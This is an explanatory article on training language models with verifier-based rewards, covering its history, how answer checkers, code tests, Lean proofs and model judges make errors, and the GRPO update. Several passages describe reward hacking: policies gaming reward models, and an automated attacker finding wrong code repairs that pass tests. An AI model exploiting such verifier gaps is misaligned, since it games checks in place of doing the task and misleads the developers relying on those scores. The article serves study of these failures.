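# Verifier-based rewards for training language models to reason

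## What is a verifier-based reward, and where did it come from?

A verifier-based reward is a score that a language model receives during training when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The check may compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to proof-checking software. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. During 2025, it became a standard way to build reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The literature often describes the reward as objective. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), for example, write of "objective, automatically verifiable reward signals" in their survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*. Whether the description is accurate depends on what "objective" means and how well the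 check works.

### From prompt to verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The probability of a complete response to a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This distribution over responses is called the policy. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield a correct response on one attempt and an incorrect one on the next.

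The response may contain reasoning as well as an answer, and the reasoning can improve the answer's accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems when fine-tuned to write out intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the final answer.

Developers can train a language model by imitation or by reward. In imitation, they supply a text and adjust the model's parameters to make each token in it more probable. Pre-training on web pages and books works this way, and so does supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Someone must first write the text, including any reasoning it contains. In training by reward, the model writes its own response, the response is scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely.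 Developers have to provide a way to score the result, but not the reasoning that leads to it.

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from feedback, gives a small example. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The response lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one by one, and puts the total, 77, inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The verifier, a few lines of code, extracts the boxed number, compares it with the stored answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1. A response that counted 1 as a prime would end in 78 and receive a reward of 0.

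The verifier ignores everything before the boxed answer. A model could mistakenly count 1 as a prime, make an addition error that cancels the first mistake, and still receive the full reward for answering 77.

The ground truth is whatever the verifier takes as correct. For the sum of primes, it is a number. For a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, it is a list of tests, which check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The program commonly earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, although some developers give partial credit.

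### The alternative: a model of human preferences

Before RLVR, reward usually came from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two responses they prefer, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The policy is then trained to raise the reward model's score. This suits requests such as explaining opportunity cost, where a good response has to be clear and helpful and there is no answer key. But the labels are expensive, and the reward model only approximates people's preferences.

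Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains hard against such an approximation. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and called it the gold model. Its preferences served as training data for smaller proxy models, and the policy trained against a proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

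R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, which measures how far training has shifted the model's probabilities. The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy. With natural logarithms, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The region past the peak is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. The constants were fitted in an artificial set-up where one model imitates another, so they may not carry over to human raters, but the true reward also rises and then falls in other settings.

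In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek report that as one of their models trained against a reward model for helpfulness, its reward went up while its performance on competitive programming problems went down. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had argued in 2024 that RLHF cannot run for long because a model soon learns to game its reward model. In the same remarks, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted, Karpathy pointed out that it is hard to give an objective reward for tasks such as summarizing an article or telling a joke.

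For problems with checkable answers, a verifier seemed to avoid both difficulties. It needs no annotators once the answers exist, and usually no second neural network. A fixed rule also has no learned quirks for the policy to discover, so a right answer seems to be the only way to earn the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, found this assumption widespread; one earlier survey had argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Verifiers do save resources, but how much depends on the task. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, whereas running software tests can take so long that Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks.

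### From school mathematics to DeepSeek-R1

Rewarding a learner for correct results is as old as reinforcement learning. Its use in language model reasoning grew out of work on school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a language model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a new problem, the generating model wrote 100 candidate solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

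That verifier selected among finished responses and did not train the model that wrote them. Like other learned reward models, it could also be fooled. Accuracy improved with up to 400 candidates but declined with more, probably because a larger search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Later work adopted the labelling rule, which counts a solution as right if its final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions pass this rule with flawed reasoning.

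In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same rule to train GPT-J on its own work. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each problem. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the next rationales. When the model failed on problems, they showed it the correct answers and asked for rationales leading to them, because it otherwise learned nothing from those problems. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly. They pointed out that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

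They also found that bad reasoning can pass a check on answers. On a test of common sense with five options per question, a guess is right one time in five. When they sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, they also collected more bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

The name came two years later, in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* kept the training objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. This training used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. Lambert recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name suited mathematics,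 where each problem has one stored answer, but fitted poorly where a checking function can accept many different responses.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's made the results noisier. The verifier also did not eliminate overoptimization, since a check on mathematics does not protect abilities it doesn't measure. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually dropped, even as training raised its rewards.

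OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first prominent model whose reasoning came from this kind of training. OpenAI disclosed little about its method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published details that other laboratories could follow, for DeepSeek-R1 and especially for its experimental forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### The R1-Zero run

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written solutions. Their hypothesis was that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

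- **Accuracy.** A mathematics response had to give its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the reference. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of prepared tests decided.
- **Format.** The response had to enclose its reasoning in designated tags, separate from the answer.

No part of the reward was based on the reasoning itself. DeepSeek's collection of reasoning prompts contained 26,000 mathematics questions, as well as programming, science and logic problems. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

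At each training step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. An algorithm called GRPO compared the responses to the same question and updated the model to make the better ones more likely. The run lasted 10,400 steps. After step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. They estimated that the run used about 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the training of the base model.

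The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. The average accuracy of a single response rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer among several responses raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew longer over the run, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the model was not explicitly rewarded for using them.

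Some of the AIME score could come from memorization, since the competition took place before the base model's training data ends in July 2024. The researchers removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but concede that this method misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence because it took place after the training data ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general assistant built on the same base.

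R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added fine-tuning on readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety, so its training used preferences as well as verifier-based rewards. Other developers soon adopted verifier-based rewards, and by December 2025 Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models.

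### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call a verifier's reward "objective" may mean that it does not depend on a rater's taste. An answer of 77 matches a stored answer of 77 whether or not anyone finds the solution elegant. They may mean that the reward is reproducible, so the same program would give the same response the same score in another laboratory a year later. Or they may mean that the reward goes to all the responses the designer wanted to reward and to no others.

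A verifier made of fixed rules has the first two properties almost by construction. A language model used as the verifier has them less reliably, because its verdict can vary with the wording of its instructions. The match with the designer's intention is in doubt. Gupta and Joshi formally separate the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits, which can be higher or lower than intended.

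A false negative is a right response that the verifier rejects. If the stored answer is "1/2" and the response ends in "0.5", a program that compares the two as strings of characters returns 0. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or larger, so 10,001 could pass for 10,000. The frequency of such errors varies greatly between verifiers.

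Both mistakes are reproducible, and neither depends on anyone's taste. The faulty checker will accept 10,001 every time, for every user, so repeating the check cannot expose the error. The error matters in training because the update raises the probability of whatever earned the reward.

The designer also chooses the aim of the reward. The response that reached 77 through two mistakes that cancelled out is correctly rewarded if the aim is a correct final answer, but its reward is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning. Comparing the answer with 77 cannot detect that false positive because it doesn't check the reasoning.

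## How does a verifier decide that an answer is right, and how often does it err?

A program that checks mathematical answers usually extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it by removing meaningless differences in notation, and compares the result with the reference answer. Each step involves choices that can cause the program to give a right answer a reward of 0 or, less often, a wrong answer a reward of 1.

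### One half against 0.5

Suppose the stored answer is 1/2 and a response correctly arrives at 0.5. The program first has to find the 0.5 in the response. Training prompts usually ask for the answer in a box, so the extractor looks for the command that draws one. If the response ends with "the probability is 0.5" and no box, a strict extractor finds nothing and the response scores 0. A lenient extractor might take the last number in the text, but if the response ends with "0.5, as shown in step 3", it would pick up the 3. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the *Tülu 3* project that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

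The program then normalizes the answer by stripping spaces, dollar signs and other typesetting marks, and by rewriting the various LaTeX commands for a fraction as one. If it leaves in the full stop that ended the sentence, the comparison may reject "0.5." when the reference is "0.5". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found checkers that accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Removing too much also causes errors. For example, a program that deletes units will accept 5 metres when the reference is 5 centimetres.

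The last step tests whether the two answers are equivalent, commonly in one of three ways. The simplest compares them character by character, so it rejects 0.5 in the earlier example. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which a checker marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3.

A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals. One half becomes 0.5, and the response passes. Since many fractions have no finite decimal form, the program has to allow some error. A typical rule accepts an answer a for a reference r if

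|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

When the reference answer is 1/3, this rule accepts 0.33333 and rejects 0.333. The allowed error grows with the reference answer and reaches 1 at 10,000, which is why the faulty checker described earlier accepted 10,001. Xin tried 1,287 off-by-one answers on that checker, and it accepted 16.0% of them. That rate mostly reflects how many large numbers the sample contained.

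A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the result is 0, the answers are equivalent, so x(x + 1) matches x² + x. The software must first parse both expressions, and it can crash or run out of time. The checker with the 10,000 problem tried comparing answers as strings first, then as numbers, then with algebra. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the others. If the training code counts a crash as 0, the policy receives the same reward as for a wrong answer.

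Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for an angle and has π/4 as its stored answer. A rule-based checker rejected the response "45°", which is the same angle in degrees. Programmers can add rules for degrees, hours and minutes, and other forms, but they cannot list every form in advance.

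### How often answer checkers reject right answers

Researchers usually report a verifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so a recall of 0.9 means it rejects 10% of correct responses.

Huang and colleagues measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had several language models answer them, and asked GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, whether each response matched the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 examples as a control and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all three checkers had a precision of 0.99 or more on mathematics, to two decimal places. Their recall was lower:

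| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mainly matches strings, while the other two can parse LaTeX. All three did much worse on the general-science questions, which cover fields such as physics and finance and have less uniform answers. Recall also fell as the models that wrote the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which the rules misjudge. If they are right, a checker that works well at the start of training will reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

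In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses rejected by a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier were right. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models then judged those responses again, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as right only if both models accepted it, which gave 87,000 right responses. When they reviewed 200 of these by hand, they found one mistake. The 38.5% is much higher than the error rates that Huang and colleagues measured because it is a share of the rejected responses only. As a share of the whole sample of over a million responses, the checker's wrongful rejections come to less than 9%, which is not far from Huang and colleagues' rates.

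The most common cause was language, where the response or the reference contained words as well as symbols. Formatting came second, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

To audit answer checkers, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite was therefore a proven error, and no human or model had to label the answers. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, even though Xin scored each only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle. Two of the configurations were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

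Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting, partly because about half of the rewrites tested under this setting changed only whitespace or punctuation. Models do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so Xin's percentages do not predict how many real responses a checker will reject. The disagreement between the two settings still matters for the claim that rule-based rewards are reproducible, because a second laboratory can install the same library, choose another setting and reward the same responses differently. According to Xin, papers almost never report the setting.

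### Programs and their tests

For code, the verifier runs the response against a set of tests. Two correct programs can look different and both pass, so equivalent forms are mostly not a problem. But an incorrect program can also pass if the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at 0. It passes every test whose list contains a positive number, but wrongly returns 0 when all the numbers are negative.

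Common test suites are small. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has an average of 3.1 tests per task (Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*). An extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. For HumanEval, a similar benchmark, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) generated 80 times as many tests as the original had. Models' measured success rates then fell by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

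Larger test suites contain errors too. Zhang trained a small model on the original MBPP tests and collected 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests. An audit under written rules confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Others failed because of faults in the test suites. Counting the programs that pass a small suite but fail a large one therefore overstates the number of false positives, perhaps by a factor of two. The real false positives recur whenever the model writes the same wrong program.

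The same weakness affects larger software tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair a bug in a real code repository, and tests check whether the repair works. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used an automated attacker to search for repairs that are known to be wrong but still pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, it succeeded on at least 25.0%.

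Rajan confirmed the SWE-bench results by running the wrong repairs against the correct ones, but could not do this for R2E-Gym, where the evidence is weaker. Both figures count tasks on which a determined search found at least one gap, so the share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass could be much lower. For training, though, even one gap matters, because the policy also searches for whatever earns a reward.

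### Proofs in Lean

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training, but a proof assistant can check them if someone first translates the problem into a formal language. In Lean, the formal language most commonly used to train language models, both the statement and its proof are computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows the rules of logic. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement with mathematical certainty.

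The kernel does not check whether the formal statement says what the original problem meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, collected examples where it does not:

- **Part of the task is missing.** A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The formal version contains only the inequality.
- **Arithmetic works differently.** Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The condition a − b = 0 then holds whenever a is at most b, whereas the author of the problem probably meant that they are equal.
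- **The assumptions contradict each other.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem has a trivial proof that says nothing about the problem. An earlier version of one combinatorics problem had this fault.

Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, found an easy proof of the formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. The proof was valid but did not answer his original question.

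To see how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that there was a fault, for instance by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. These counts do not give an error rate, because many warnings are false alarms, several versions contain the same problems, and one benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults.

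The faults can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems that were impossible to solve because of proven faults. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals. After the correction, one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, faults had made some statements too easy, and the provers' success rates fell on a corrected version. If such statements were used for training, a model would earn nothing on the impossible ones and would be rewarded on the easy ones for proving less than the problem required.

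The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let one command report success even though the kernel had not properly checked a proof. It affected at least three of the proofs DeepSeek claimed for its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model. The Lean developers have fixed the bug, and the community has released a stricter checking tool.

Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, a system that automatically translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision is 84.5%, well below that of the rule-based checkers on mathematics, even though Lean checks every proof.

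### Language models that compare answers

Developers can also ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. The prompt contains the reference answer and the answer from the response, often with the question, and the model returns 1 or 0. It can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative verifiers return the verdict directly.

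One common arrangement applies rules first and uses a model to check only the answers the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested it with Math-Verify and general-verifier, a small model trained for verification. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their mathematics sets, recall rose from 0.877 to 0.976 and precision fell only from 0.988 to 0.980.

Models help most as verifiers when the answer is a complicated object. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a test from problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They had people decide, in 168 cases, whether the response matched the reference answer. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the human judgments in 94.05% of cases, and Math-Verify in 5.95%.

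Those two numbers add up to 100% because Aggarwal and colleagues took only cases on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, so exactly one of the two had to be right each time. The result shows that o3 is usually right when they differ on such answers, but 94% is not Math-Verify's overall error rate, even on complicated objects. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that played no part in the selection, agreed with the people in 95.24% of the cases.

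Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues found a language model less accurate than a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

A false-positive rate of 33.6% is compatible with the high precision that Huang and colleagues found, because the models, prompts and measures differ. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are right, so it also depends on how many responses were wrong to begin with. If 80 of 100 responses were right, a verifier with the error rates of Cai's language model would accept about 67 right responses and 7 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.91. If only 20 were right, it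 would accept about 17 right responses and 27 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.38. A policy at the start of training on hard problems resembles the second case, so a verifier that looks precise on a strong model's answers may mostly reward wrong responses from a weak one.

Language models used as verifiers can accept a response that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with several kinds of invalid answer, one of which had no content. The 16 verifiers they tested accepted between 0.2% and 44.4% of these contentless answers. Larger models generally accepted fewer, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 18.9%. The two discriminative verifiers accepted 0.2% each.

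Zhao and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, found that some general models accepted invalid responses much more often. The average acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues had measured only 0.4% for Qwen2.5-72B on answers without content. The two studies used different invalid responses and different instructions. Huang and colleagues' printed instructions for ordinary models include one to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain part of the gap. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

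### Why some verifiers reject and others accept

Most of these results follow from what the verifier compares. An answer key contains one form of the right answer. A wrong answer will hardly ever match it, but a right answer can take many forms that the rules do not recognize, so the errors are mostly right answers that the verifier rejects. A test suite checks a program's behaviour on a few inputs. A right program passes however it is written, but a wrong program may also behave correctly on those inputs, so the errors are mostly wrong programs that the verifier accepts. Language models used as verifiers recognize more forms than rules do, but tend to accept too many wrong answers.

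Tests usually err by accepting wrong answers, but a test written by a language model may reject correct ones because it checks for something the task never required. When language models wrote new tests to close the gaps that Rajan's attacker had found, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. Rajan also cites an earlier study in which only 9.21% of the test suites written by language models both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones.

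Rules can also accept answers they should reject. The checker that passed 10,001 for 10,000 did so because its author chose a relative tolerance. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark that asks a model to find the logical rule separating two groups of examples. The checker's author chose to test only whether the response assigns each example to the correct group. That comparison is exact, but a response can pass by listing the examples one by one, without giving any rule.

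A model can also lean towards rejection. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The researchers made the wrong responses by corrupting right ones, which may make them easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes. Even so, knowing whether a verifier is a set of rules or a neural network is not enough to predict whether it will err more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones.

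### When the reference answer is wrong

Most of the measurements of answer checkers above assume that the stored answer is correct. Huang and colleagues even instructed GPT-4o to compare the two answers without solving the problem. A precision of 0.99 therefore means that 99% of the accepted answers match the stored answer.

A wrong key produces both kinds of error at once. The verifier rejects right responses and rewards any response that makes the same mistake as the key. One ProverBench problem asks for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, its stated solution is

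x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The correct formula swaps u and x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and gives u = 2. With these values, the correct formula yields 2 + √3, which fits n = 1, but the stated one yields 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. A more careful Lean translation would not have helped, because the error was already in the text.

Estimates of how often references are wrong vary with the dataset and with what counts as a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu, Xia and colleagues found faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. In PRM800K, where people marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, about 20% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask a model to write database queries. They also collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, to use as false labels, but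 16.4% of these answers were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete, and others because the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

Some training sets have no human reference answers. For the 248,748 problems in their training collection, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times, and they stored an answer if at least five of the eight agreed. The same answer can appear in different forms, so they also asked GPT-OSS-120B which answers were equivalent. It sometimes matched a first answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third, so they wrote a procedure to resolve such conflicts.

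GPT-OSS-120B also served as the verifier during training, so a mistake it makes consistently could enter the answer key and pass the check. Many of the reference answers must still be correct, since models trained on them improved on AIME problems, whose answers come from the competition. But the reward here measures agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, and we don't know how often its majority answer is wrong.

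## How does a mark of right or wrong change the model?

The verifier only returns a number, and a separate algorithm uses that number to make small changes to the model's parameters. The common algorithms all compare a response's score with the usual score for its prompt. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to each problem and each token.

### From expected reward to an update

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y to a given prompt, and R(y) the reward for that response. Training tries to maximize the expected reward

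J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. When the reward is 1 or 0, J is simply the success rate p, the probability that the verifier accepts a sampled response.

To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, which gives the effect on J of a small change in each parameter. It cannot differentiate the verifier, which is an ordinary program, but it doesn't have to. The reward for a particular response is a fixed number, and only π(y) depends on the parameters. The gradient of log π(y) equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y), so

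∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a sample of responses can estimate it. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, generates some responses, multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, as *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) spells out.

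With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong responses contribute nothing to this estimate. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces the variation without changing the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the subtracted term b∇log π(y) averages to zero. If b is close to the success rate, right responses get a positive score and wrong ones get a negative score. Researchers call this score, R(y) − b, the advantage.

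The success rate is a good baseline, but it has to be estimated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm common in RLHF, trains a second neural network to predict the expected reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this network adds substantial computation for language models. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, doesn't use a second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

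### Eight responses, two of them right

GRPO computes the advantage of response i as

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

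Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including the tokens that restate the problem and those that put the final answer in a box. The update then makes each token of the two right responses more likely, given the text before it, and each token of the six wrong responses less likely.

A safeguard limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. The algorithm often makes several updates from the same batch, so it tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common setting, in which a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the updates once this ratio exceeds 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 0.8. Some versions of the algorithm also penalize the policy for moving away from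 a reference model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a simple formula for the update from one group, leaving aside the safeguard and the division by response length. Let s₊ be the average of ∇log π over the right responses and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the GRPO update is exactly

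g = σ (s₊ − s₋)

The direction leads away from the wrong responses and towards the right ones. The factor σ depends only on how many responses were right. This may look odd, since GRPO divides by σ, but the centred rewards alone produce a factor of σ², and the division removes one of the two. For groups of eight, the numbers are:

| Right responses | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division (GRPO) | Factor without division |
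|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

### Should the algorithm divide by the standard deviation?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued against dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the table, a group with one right response has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% without the division. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out this step.

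Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes what training maximizes. Without the division, the algorithm maximizes the average success rate. With it, and with large groups, the algorithm maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's success rate on a problem. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of the function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05. An extra percentage point of success on a problem the model solves 5% of the time therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as an extra point on one it solves half the time. This weighting may be a bias or a sensible priority, depending on what the developer wants.

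Experiments disagree on whether dividing by the group's standard deviation helps. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO, which does this division, improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, which omits it, stalled on them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all on an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that all three performed similarly. Since theirs was by far the largest of these experiments, the choice probably matters little for ordinary mathematics training.

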